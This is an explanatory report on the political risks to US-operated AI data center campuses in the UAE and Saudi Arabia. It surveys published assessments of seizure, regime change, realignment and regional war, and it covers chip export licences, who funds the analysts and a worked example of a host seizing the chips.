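# Published assessments of political risk to US-operated AI campuses in the Gulf, 2024–2026

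## What are the US-operated AI campuses in the Gulf?

An AI campus is a site with one or more large data centers, which hold specialised chips for training and running artificial intelligence models. American companies are planning and building several in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. The largest is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, with a planned power capacity of 5 gigawatts. Its first large cluster of chips is Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and the software company Oracle plan to run. Microsoft has committed money to data centers in the UAE, and Amazon and Elon Musk's company xAI have announced Saudi projects with Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

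A campus counts as US-operated if an American company runs it day to day, whoever owns the land, buildings or chips. In the Gulf, the owner is often a company close to the host country's government. Since 2024, think tanks, members of Congress, US agencies and individual experts have published assessments of the political risks of this arrangement. Most of their disagreements are about who could switch the machines off, remove them, or let others use them.

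### What a cluster of AI chips is for

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights. Producing and using them takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which chips sold by Nvidia and AMD do in parallel. Engineers connect thousands of these chips with a fast network to form a cluster. The industry calls the cluster's capacity compute and measures it in chips or in the megawatts of electricity the cluster draws.

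A cluster can train a model or serve one. In training, the chips work together for weeks or months to produce the weights. They must be close together because they constantly exchange results, but the cluster can be almost anywhere with enough electricity, since no customer is waiting for an answer.

Serving means answering users' requests with a finished model, and distance delays the answers. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a request to a data center 3,200 kilometres away takes at least 32 milliseconds for the round trip. A round trip between Abu Dhabi and the east coast of the United States takes more than 100 milliseconds. This delay is hardly noticeable when a chatbot takes several seconds to write a page, but it matters more in a spoken conversation or when a program calls a model hundreds of times in a row. Some customers, especially governments,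 also want their data to stay in the country.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) bases the official case for Abu Dhabi on serving models, because American cloud companies there could reach everyone within 3,200 kilometres, nearly half of the world's population, with little delay. The plans for xAI's Saudi site also include training, according to Blackridge Research's *HUMAIN & xAI Partner to Develop Data Center in Saudi Arabia*. Whether a cluster trains or serves a model matters less for security than for speed, because both kinds need a copy of the weights on site, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

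### Why companies went to the Gulf

Electricity for data centers is hard to get in the United States. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that grid limits could delay around 20% of planned data centers. Imports met 71% of US demand for large power transformers in 2023, so new grid connections also depend on foreign factories. Companies also face local opposition, with 70% of Americans in a 2026 Gallup poll opposing AI data centers in their area. Because the poll came after companies signed agreements in 2025, it better explains why they are still looking abroad than why they signed.

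The Gulf states could offer land and cheap energy, but at full capacity the Abu Dhabi campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). They could also offer money. The Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund behind Humain, holds about $1 trillion, and in Abu Dhabi the local partner is paying for buildings that American companies will run.

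Speed was the other attraction, although the measured advantage was small. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in an online journal of law and security policy, cites a model of data center economics in which connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE before the war with Iran, compared with two years in the United States. The analysis still credits the Gulf, and especially the UAE, with a clear pre-war lead in building large projects quickly. That lead may be greater for gigawatt-scale projects, where American grids are tightest, than at 100 megawatts.

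Gulf governments wanted the campuses because they need American chips to build an AI industry that could partly replace oil. Just Security reports that some observers suspected the governments also wanted to give Washington a lasting stake in their defense.

### The Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE

President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus on 15 May 2025. The plan called for a 10-square-mile site powered by nuclear, solar and gas. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, builds the campus, and several American companies operate it in partnership. The compute is for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and other cloud providers that win approval. It is less clear who holds the land, since the published terms deal with construction and access to the compute.

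Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the developer G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The distinction between the company and the state would therefore matter little in a dispute between the US and UAE governments.

Stargate UAE is the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster whose cost Reuters puts at $30 billion. According to the partners' joint release, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE*, G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco provides security and networking. G42 also pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. The research group Epoch AI lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user in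 *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in its directory of large data centers. If that is right, the American companies own neither the buildings nor the hardware, and their control over the site comes from operating it.

In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI said it expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026, but by early December 2026 there was no public report of the campus running. G42 had told Reuters in September that work was progressing as planned. Epoch AI's entry of 23 November 2026 lists the running capacity as zero and projects that the first two buildings will start up in December. That projection deserves some caution because it relies on an old image and a comparison with a delayed project. The newest satellite image in the entry dates from November 2025, when both buildings were partly complete. Epoch AI estimated the start date by comparing them with a similar data center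 in Ajman, another of the emirates, which is itself more than a year behind schedule.

Epoch AI expresses the planned size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same total performance. It expects about 253,000 from the first 200 megawatts and about 2 million from the full gigawatt. Its median date for the full gigawatt is January 2028. Compute would grow eightfold while power grows fivefold, which implies that the later buildings will use newer, more efficient chips. The other 4 gigawatts of the campus have no comparable schedule, and Emirati officials are now considering splitting them among several sites.

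### Microsoft in the UAE

Microsoft has committed to spending $15.2 billion through 2029 on cloud and AI data centers, among other things, according to Atalan in *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*. Microsoft operates its own cloud service, Azure, in the Emirates. Atalan doesn't break down the total, so it is unclear from the figure how much will go to chips or whether Microsoft owns or rents the buildings that house them. The total is not comparable with the price of Stargate UAE because it covers a multiyear spending plan rather than a single site.

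Amazon also runs cloud data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. They predate the AI campuses and serve ordinary business customers, but Iran struck them in March 2026, which makes them the closest thing to a precedent for an attack on the campuses.

### Humain, Amazon and xAI in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia put its AI plans into one state company, Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025 and the Public Investment Fund owns. MEED (2026), a Middle East business publication, reported that Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, agreed non-binding terms in October 2025 for a minority stake that would leave the fund with the majority. Humain aims to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, which Atalan puts at about 6 gigawatts.

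The projects Humain has started are much smaller. It broke ground on data centers in Riyadh and Dammam with up to 100 megawatts each, and its chief executive expected both to open in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). It has secured up to $1.2 billion in financing for as much as 250 megawatts. In May 2026 it put out a tender for infrastructure at a 6-gigawatt campus in east Riyadh. Sites that Humain both owns and runs are not US-operated. American companies supply the chips, and American influence over these sites comes mainly through the conditions on the chips' sale.

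The two projects with American partners are harder to classify as US-operated. In November 2025 Humain announced a deal with Nvidia and Amazon to place 150,000 Nvidia chips in data centers in a new "AI Zone" in Riyadh (Fortune, 2025). The report does not specify how Amazon and Humain will divide ownership of the chips and buildings, or which of them will run the site, so it may not be an Amazon data center in the same sense as the ones in the UAE.

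xAI's project came out in the same week. Musk said that xAI would develop a 500-megawatt data center with Humain, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025), while Fortune described Humain as building it for xAI. The difference matters for control. Blackridge Research lists design, construction and operations among Humain's contributions, and frontier models and the tuning of large clusters among xAI's. On that division xAI would be closer to a tenant, running its models on machines that a Saudi state company looks after. The deal is so far a framework agreement, as Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* describes it, and the contracts that follow could still change who does what.

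### Chips promised and chips delivered

Exporting advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia required an export license, which is US government permission to ship to a named buyer. Saudi buyers still need one. The May 2025 deals were largely about how many licenses Washington would grant. The preliminary agreement with the UAE involved 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, beginning in 2025, according to AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*. One fifth was to go to G42, and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE. G42's share matches the 100,000 chips a year that Just Security says the company had sought. In return, Reuters reports, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate data centers in the United States.

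The Saudi terms were looser. According to Fortune's (2025) account of the May announcements, Humain spoke of hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips over five years and up to 500 megawatts, and the first order was for 18,000 chips. A later Humain press release raised the figure to 600,000 chips over three years.

Deliveries have been far below all of these numbers. The Commerce Department approved no exports under the UAE agreement until October 2025, when it reportedly granted Nvidia licences to supply American customers there. In November it authorised 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain, enough by Just Security's estimate to fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country. G42's data center would be half the size of Stargate UAE's first phase. Even if all 35,000 chips had gone to G42, it would have had about a third of what it wanted for a single year.

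Authorisation also does not mean that a chip has been installed. As of July 2026, only a "first batch" of unspecified size had reached G42. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025. By the end of August 2026, a cluster of AMD chips in Saudi Arabia was serving Humain's customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The cluster is one of the few parts of the programme known to be working. None of these accounts gives a total for the chips that American companies have brought in for their own use, so they don't show what fraction of the 500,000 a year has arrived.

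The US has since lifted most of the legal limit in the UAE. In July 2026 the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for the Emirati government, G42 and a list of American companies including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). It did not do the same for Saudi Arabia.

### The four triggers

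A trigger here means an event that could cause the American operator or the US government to lose the use or control of a campus. The published assessments discuss four triggers.

- Seizure: the host state, or whoever replaces its government, takes control of chips or buildings without the operator's consent.
- Regime change: the ruling family or government with which Washington made the deal loses power, and its successor does not feel bound by the terms.
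- Realignment: the host state moves its security or technology ties away from the United States, usually towards China.
- Regional war: fighting in the Gulf damages a campus, or cuts it off from power, data cables, supplies or staff.

One event can lead to another, as when a new government seizes a campus that the previous one had invited in. Diversion, a separate risk, occurs when controlled chips, or remote access to them, reach a country or user that US rules exclude. This can happen quietly while the campus runs normally and the host remains a US partner.

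### Timeline

- October 2023: The US Commerce Department extends its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which sets worldwide limits on AI chip exports.
- May 2025: The Trump administration drops the rule; the UAE–US AI Campus, Stargate UAE and Humain's first chip deals become public.
- October 2025: The Commerce Department reportedly grants Nvidia its first licences under the UAE agreement, for American customers.
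- November 2025: The department authorises 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain; Humain announces its projects with Amazon and xAI.
- March 2026: Iranian attacks damage Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain.
- July 2026: The Commerce Department ends the licence requirement for the UAE government and approved companies.
- September 2026: Reuters reports that the UAE is revising the plan for the Abu Dhabi campus.
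- 16 November 2026: The department tightens controls on chips for overseas data centers and adds licence requirements for five countries, none of them in the Gulf, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).
- 23 November 2026: Epoch AI lists Stargate UAE as under construction, with no capacity running.

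## Who has assessed the risk, and how?

Most of the published assessments come from Washington think tanks. The others come from a consultancy, a research group, a foreign-policy magazine and the Congressional Research Service. Nearly all rely on the judgement of experts on the region or the technology, who reason from past events to what might happen next. One includes a financial model. None is known to give a probability for seizure, regime change, realignment or regional war.

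### When the assessments appeared

The May 2025 deals, the Iranian strikes of March 2026 and the US export rule of July 2026 each changed the facts that analysts had to work with.

There was no announced campus to assess before the deals. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2024) is a general briefing on US policy for members of Congress, updated periodically. The version of 8 August 2024 predates the deals, and the service published another on 21 May 2025, six days after the two presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus.

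In July 2025, after the plans became public, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) advised Washington to keep developing secure data centers with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop the two countries from overtaking the US in compute. *If Compute is the New Oil*, a commentary by Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), examined the danger of war. Its warning about attacks was a forecast, written in early 2026 when a conflict was looming but had not begun.

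After 1 March 2026, naming war as a risk no longer required foresight. The consultancy DGA Group published *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers tested* (2026) nine days after the first strikes. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) followed in April. In May, Responsible Statecraft published *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), and the Middle East Institute published a more confident piece, Soliman's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (2026). In June, the Carnegie Endowment published *The Compute Coalition* by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), which contains the financial model.

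The export rule took effect on 10 July, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's note *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Approved users in the UAE no longer needed licences, so safeguards that earlier authors had tied to individual licences became much weaker there. Soliman returned to the subject within a week in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*. Brookings published *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) in August, and the Congressional Research Service updated its briefing on 30 September. The most recent assessment is Elizabeth Dent's *The Gulf Is America’s Next AI Security Test*, a commentary published by the Washington Institute on 19 November.

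Most of these authors assessed a design that the UAE may not build. Only Dent's piece, the last congressional update and Jesse Marks's AGSI commentary came out after Reuters reported on the revised plan on 11 September.

| Date | Author and body | Type | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Aug 2024 | Congressional Research Service | Congressional document | Summary of policy and events |
| 21 May 2025 | Congressional Research Service | Congressional document | Update |
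| 29 Jul 2025 | CNAS | Think-tank paper | Expert judgement |
| Early 2026 | Yacoubian and Zabin, CSIS | Commentary | Reasoning from earlier attacks |
| 10 Mar 2026 | DGA Group | Consultancy note | Judgement, no published method |
| 10 Apr 2026 | Epoch AI | Newsletter | Economic reasoning, quick research |
| 13 May 2026 | Responsible Statecraft | Commentary | Argument about why Iran chose its targets |
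| 22 May 2026 | Soliman, Middle East Institute | Commentary | Talks with officials and industry, interception figures |
| 8 Jun 2026 | Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Carnegie | Think-tank paper | Financial model and expert judgement |
| 16 Jul 2026 | Soliman, Middle East Institute | Commentary | Expert judgement |
| 3 Aug 2026 | Brookings | Scoping paper | Survey of risks, two private roundtables |
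| 23 Sep 2026 | Marks, AGSI | Commentary | Polls, energy data, expert judgement |
| 30 Sep 2026 | Congressional Research Service | Congressional document | Update |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Dent, Washington Institute | Commentary | Analysis of export rules and ties to China |

### What the methods can support

The Carnegie model estimates the lifetime value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center in ten countries, including the UAE but not Saudi Arabia. Phillips-Robins and colleagues project twelve years of revenue and subtract the costs of chips, construction, electricity, staff and taxes. They then add the value of the business at the end of that period, which they set at eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. They discount future money by about 6% a year after inflation, so a war that only slows construction can still reduce a project's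 value by delaying its revenue.

Such a model can show how much a given disruption would cost, but not how likely it is. The paper models two war scenarios for the UAE. In the milder one, construction takes six months longer, building costs other than computing equipment rise by 10%, and war insurance costs 0.5% of the capital investment each year. The severe scenario doubles all three numbers. The paper doesn't assign a probability to either scenario, and the operator keeps the data center in both. The model accounts for the danger of destruction only through the insurance premium, and it leaves out seizure, regime change and realignment. A separate chapter, based on expert judgement, discusses the Gulf states' ties to China.

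The paper acknowledges that its model relies mainly on public data and assumes the same revenue in every country. It calls its construction timelines subjective estimates and places more confidence in the broad trends than in any single figure. The modeled data center is also a tenth the size of Stargate UAE.

Experts are better at identifying how a campus could be lost than at estimating how likely that is. Yacoubian and Zabin reasoned from the 2019 drone attack on Saudi oil facilities and the cutting of Red Sea data cables in 2024. Precedents like these are good evidence that valuable infrastructure in the region is exposed, but they give little idea of how often an attacker would choose a data center over a refinery.

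Soliman drew on conversations with Gulf officials and industry sources. These help show what the governments intend, though officials courting investors have reason to sound confident. Soliman's figures for intercepted Iranian missiles and drones are firmer evidence, but they cover attacks on all kinds of targets, so the interception rate for a single campus under deliberate attack could be quite different. The Epoch AI author, whose background is in the economics of AI, claims no expertise in war or diplomacy and calls the findings tentative, so that piece is a better guide to how a long war would affect the supply of compute than to whether one will happen.

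DGA Group expects most American and Gulf investors to keep seeing the geopolitical risk as manageable. That prediction about investors could come true even if they are wrong about the risk. In its five published takeaways, the firm does not explain how it reached the prediction or what level of loss would count as manageable.

The Congressional Research Service informs members of Congress without recommending a policy, so its briefings are more useful for showing what the US government knew and required at a given date than for ranking risks.

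The Brookings document is a scoping paper that sets out questions for later research. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, a summary from a Mexican university, credits it to six authors. The Brookings paper describes several kinds of risk, including theft, foreign jurisdiction, dependence on the host and physical attack. Papers due over the nine months to about May 2027 are to assess how likely and how severe these threats are.

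### The nearest thing to a probability

The closest available number comes from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. On 2 January 2026 it opened *Before 26 December 2026, will Iran's national military forces attempt to execute* (2026), a question about whether Iran would attempt a military strike on any of the six Gulf Cooperation Council states, which include the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Before the war, users put the chance at 59%, about twice their figure a month earlier.

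The chance of losing a campus this way was much lower than 59%, because a missile shot down on its way to Qatar would have been enough for a "yes". For a campus to be lost, Iran would have had to strike the right country, aim at the campus, get through the air defenses and do lasting damage. Estimating the probability of loss would mean multiplying 59% by the probability of each further step, and nobody has published those probabilities.

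The crowd also has a short record on the subject. Good Judgment Open asked an earlier version of the question, *Before 22 August 2025, will Iran's national military forces attempt to execute*, which closed with a "yes" in June 2025, the month Iran fired missiles at a US base in Qatar. The crowd's forecast was 33% when the question closed. This one result doesn't discredit the forecasters, since events with a 33% chance should happen a third of the time.

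### Who pays for the assessments

Several of these bodies take money from governments or companies with a stake in the campuses. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, supports the Brookings project on overseas data centers. The project's disclosure gives no amount, but Brookings (2026) places Google.org and Amazon each in the $500,000 to $999,999 band in its list of contributors for the second half of 2025. Brookings says each publication represents only its authors' views. It does not accept anonymous donations from companies or governments.

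The Middle East Institute, where Soliman is a senior fellow, receives much more from the Gulf. Middle East Institute's *2024 Contributors* (2025) lists $1,775,000 from the UAE embassy and $770,000 from the Qatari embassy. Smaller gifts from the embassies of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman brought the Gulf embassies' total to $2.65 million that year. Aramco Americas, part of the Saudi state oil company, gave $200,000, and G42, the developer of the Abu Dhabi campus, gave $25,000. Middle East Institute's *2025 Contributors* (2025), which covers January to September, lists another $1,312,500 from the UAE embassy and $1,000,000 from Qatar's. The institute's policy, *Intellectual Independence*, bars donors from influencing research or recommendations and guarantees scholars "complete research independence".

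CSIS receives smaller sums, and more of them come from companies. Its *Our Donors* covers October 2024 to September 2025. The *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* page lists the UAE and Qatar at $100,000 to $249,999 each. The *Corporations* page lists Amazon and Aramco at $250,000 or more; Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Cisco at $100,000 to $249,999; and Nvidia at $50,000 to $99,999. CSIS describes its relations with government donors as transparent.

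The Carnegie Endowment says it does not let donors approve drafts or influence findings. It has taken at least $13.8 million from foreign governments since 2019, according to the Quincy Institute's Think Tank Funding Tracker (2026). The Washington Institute says it accepts donations only from American citizens, foundations, corporations and institutions. It does not disclose its donors, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*, so outsiders cannot check who they are.

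Gulf money also reaches many other think tanks. The Quincy Institute (2025) counted $16.7 million from the UAE to 50 leading US foreign-policy think tanks over five years, more than from any other country. In 2024 the UAE gave at least $3.1 million, second to Canada, while Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute magazine listed in the table, puts Saudi Arabia's gifts that year at $620,000. These figures are minimums because about 40% of the think tanks name no donors. The institute has its own position in this debate, having opposed the war with Iran and suggested that funding might explain other institutions' support for it.

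Consultancies disclose less about their interests. DGA Group, which advises companies, does not say in its published takeaways whether any of its clients invest in Gulf data centers or work for Gulf governments, so readers can't tell whether the firm has a stake in its conclusion that investment will prove resilient.

None of this is evidence that a donor decided a conclusion. CSIS takes money from the UAE, Qatar and Aramco, yet before the war it published a warning about attacks. The Middle East Institute takes more from the UAE and published a much more optimistic view, but Soliman may simply hold that view. Donors can also influence which subjects get studied, which a donor list would not reveal.

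### How to infer a ranking

Few of these authors set out to rank the four triggers. Where an author gives an explicit ranking, this comparison uses it. Otherwise, the top trigger is the one the author argues for at greatest length or, if length doesn't settle it, the one the proposed safeguards address.

The rule's weakness is that the space given to a trigger is a poor measure of its danger. Authors write about what has just happened and what they know best. A commentary from May 2026 would dwell on Iranian drones even if its author thought a later break with Washington more likely. An author may also spend pages on an unlikely event because it would be disastrous, so length mixes likelihood with severity. The rule could even assign a top trigger to the Brookings paper, which deliberately leaves that judgement for later.

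Recommending safeguards also biases how analysts rank risks. They can propose air defenses, spare power supplies or tighter rules on access to chips, but much less against a coup, so they will tend to rank regime change low whether or not they consider it likely.

The assessments are also not independent of one another. Soliman wrote two of them, Marks cites the Brookings paper, and a commentary in Small Wars Journal relies on CSIS for its account of Iran's target list. Several assessments that name the same trigger may be repeating one piece of evidence.

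## Could a host government or its successor take the chips?

The UAE and Saudi Arabia could physically take over a data center on their own soil. Their police and soldiers control the territory, and state-linked companies build the facilities and supply the power. Analysts disagree about why a government would do this and what the chips would be worth to it afterwards.

### Aschenbrenner's warning

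In a June 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early version of the argument that a host government might seize the chips. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and was starting a firm to invest in advanced AI. He expected AI systems to match the best human experts by 2027 or 2028 and then take over AI research. He thought a country with enough chips could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers and make ten years of progress in one, so that a lead of even a couple of years might decide a military contest.

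If Aschenbrenner was right, the location of the chips would matter a great deal. Companies were planning Gulf data centers as ordinary infrastructure for products such as ChatGPT, but he thought this leap might happen on the clusters due three to five years later. He wanted those clusters in the United States or allied democracies. An authoritarian host could copy the weights of the most advanced model and pass them to China, or "just seize the compute". Even a host that did neither would gain influence from having the option.

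Aschenbrenner supposed that Middle Eastern dictatorships hosted 25% of compute and seized it. The United States would then have three times as much as they did, which he considered a thin margin. Patel asked why the ratio should matter if a country needs only enough compute to start the process. Aschenbrenner answered that a third as much compute could still run 33 million capable scientists, perhaps enough to invent new biological weapons. He added that a close rival would leave the United States less time to make its own systems safe.

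The assumed 25% share for the Gulf was high. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in 2025 and 14% were in China, which leaves little more than a tenth for all other countries combined. To reach 25%, the Gulf would have to build much faster than everyone else for several years.

Later in 2024, several experts told Transformer, a publication on AI, that they worried about less visible losses at Gulf data centers. Yusuf Mahmood of RAND, a US research organization, expected model weights to be significantly harder to secure abroad. Konstantin Pilz of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, said US intelligence services would be less able to prevent or investigate a theft there. Pilz also said a host could smuggle chips to China, rent them to Chinese users over the internet,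 or train models and send China the models instead.

None of the experts mentioned confiscation. A host could do everything Pilz described without closing the data center or causing the open break with Washington that a seizure would.

### Leverage after the chips arrive

Washington can attach conditions to chips before they ship, but once delivered they are on the host's territory. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, written soon after the May 2025 announcements, examines how leverage will shift over the years as the deals play out. If the Gulf states broke the terms, the United States could withdraw or limit licences. If the Gulf states decided that Washington had broken its side, or that AI had become too important to leave in American hands, they could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or try to take the chips. The analysis doesn't estimate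 how likely any of these outcomes is.

The growing importance of AI is the harder motive to guard against. The US government can keep its side of a bargain, but it can't stop AI from becoming more valuable, which makes the campuses more tempting to seize.

Money already spent usually strengthens a host government, which, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, can more easily regulate, inspect and bargain with a company that has sunk capital into its territory. In Abu Dhabi, however, much of the capital is Emirati. If Epoch AI is right that this includes the Stargate UAE chips, a seizure would mainly mean shutting OpenAI and Oracle out of machines that an Emirati company already owned. Just Security warned about this arrangement in 2025, saying that if G42 owned the whole cluster and American companies only rented it, US officials would have more reason to fear that a national project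 would absorb every chip on the site.

In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Chavez (2025) found that the local partner in most Gulf deals owns the data center's physical infrastructure but not the chips and other computing hardware. A government that took the chips at such a site would be confiscating someone else's property.

Four months after the deals, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment gave the same three options for the Gulf states in Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* (2025). Winter-Levy said the Gulf states would depend on foreign technology for the foreseeable future because only the United States could produce advanced chips at scale.

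Supporters of the deals considered such dangers manageable. *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, accepts that the agreements raise real concerns but concludes that Washington could address them all.

### What a host would need besides the chips

A government could seize a data center more easily than it could use it. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) accepted that a state might pool several companies' chips to build one very large model, but judged that nationalising and combining existing data centers "would not be straightforward". They wrote this on 16 May 2025, a day after the Abu Dhabi campus became public. Their judgement is compatible with what Winter-Levy later told Arab News, since a Gulf state could try to seize the chips and then struggle to use them.

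The way clusters work suggests several obstacles, though the commentary doesn't list them. Each company builds its own network for its chips, so a host that wanted one giant training cluster would have to connect machines in separate buildings. It would also have to take over or replace the software that American staff use to run them. Microsoft, for example, operates its Azure cloud as a separate enclave inside G42's data centers, according to Chavez. The host would need engineers for this work, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that many countries seeking chips are short of AI talent.

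The layout of the campus also affects how useful seized chips would be, because a large training run is harder to spread over distant sites than to keep at one. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the revised plan as a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites. Reuters attributes the change to the war with Iran, so any protection against seizure is apparently a side effect.

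A host would not always need to pool its chips, though. Running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than a large training run, so separate sites could run many copies in parallel. Aschenbrenner's 33 million scientists would be such copies. He also told Patel that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, uses compute in much the same way as running a finished model does. A host that had already copied a strong model's weights would therefore lose little from having its chips in several places. Without the weights, it would have to train its own model, and the difficulty of pooling chips would be a serious obstacle.

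A government that seized the chips would also lose its suppliers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy say AI chips need replacing after only three to five years, which makes the threat to refuse future export licences Washington's strongest tool. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that AI systems also need frequent updates to stay competitive, so a stolen model would fall behind without access to its developer.

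The July 2026 rule has since changed the threat over licences, because Washington would now have to restore the licence requirement in the UAE before it could refuse a licence. It would probably do so at once after an open seizure, but would find this harder to justify if a partner had merely become uncooperative.

### A worked example from the UAE deal

The preliminary UAE agreement reportedly allowed 500,000 chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and 400,000 to American companies in the UAE. After three years, G42 would hold 300,000 chips and the American companies 1.2 million. If the UAE seized the American share, its stock would grow fivefold, from 300,000 to 1.5 million. The increase would also be fivefold after one or two years, because each delivery is split in the same proportion.

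Without replacements, the stock would then shrink. If each year's chips arrive together at the end of the year and the seizure comes just after the third delivery, one batch is new, one is a year old and one is two years old.

| Time since the seizure | Chips left if they last three years | Chips left if they last five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 1 year | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
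| 2 years | 500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 3 years | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 years | 0 | 500,000 |
| 5 years | 0 | 0 |

A host that respected the deal would keep receiving 100,000 chips a year. If chips last three years, G42 would hold a steady 300,000, and a government that seized the chips would fall below that level in the third year. That government would run 1.5 million chips in the first year, 1 million in the second and 500,000 in the third, for a total of 3 million chip-years. G42 would need ten years to get as many chip-years from its lawful supply, though it would catch up sooner in computing work because each new batch would contain better chips.

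The decline could also be slower than the table implies. A commercial operator replaces chips when newer ones are more profitable, while a government under embargo would have strong reason to keep old ones running. Faults and a lack of spare parts would speed up the decline.

Seized chips would lose value as newer clusters were built, even if none of the chips failed. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the compute used to train the largest models had been growing about 3.2 times a year. At that rate, a seized cluster that matched the world's largest would be a tenth of the size of the leader two years later. This makes seizure a poor way to build a lasting AI industry. It could still be worthwhile in the kind of crisis Aschenbrenner feared, in which a year of intense AI research settles the balance of power. The two sides of the seizure argument therefore differ mainly on how quickly AI could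 change that balance.

The example also shows that G42's lawful share would be large by itself. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Gulf companies on track to build data centers at the frontier of AI. They counted one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips as about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, G42's 200,000 chips after two years would equal about 500,000 H100s, which is above that threshold without any seizure.

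All of these figures are plans, and they are far from being carried out. Even if one company received all 35,000 chips that Washington had authorised for G42 and Humain by November 2025, it would have the equivalent of only about 87,500 H100s. Power is another limit. Just Security estimated that the full 5-gigawatt campus could hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, so 1.5 million would need about 3 gigawatts. Epoch AI does not expect even the first gigawatt until about January 2028. American companies could put some chips in their other data centers in the UAE, but a stock of 1.5 million is unlikely before the end of the decade.

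### Control without seizure

In its August 2026 paper, Brookings describes how a host government could influence a campus without sending in soldiers, either through its laws or through American dependence on the site.

Data centers operate under local law, which may let the host government make a company disclose data or change how it operates. Brookings notes that even close allies have their own legal and intelligence systems, which don't always serve American interests. Pilz told Transformer in 2024 that the more compute there is abroad, the less influence Washington has over whether people use it responsibly.

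However, legal authority does not guarantee control. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, notes that several governments can claim authority over the same site. The host country can claim it because the site is on its territory, and the operator's home country can claim it because it can give orders to the company. An American operator in the UAE would have staff and buildings there, but its headquarters and most of its business would be in the United States. If Abu Dhabi told the operator to hand over data and Washington forbade it, the operator would have to break one country's law.

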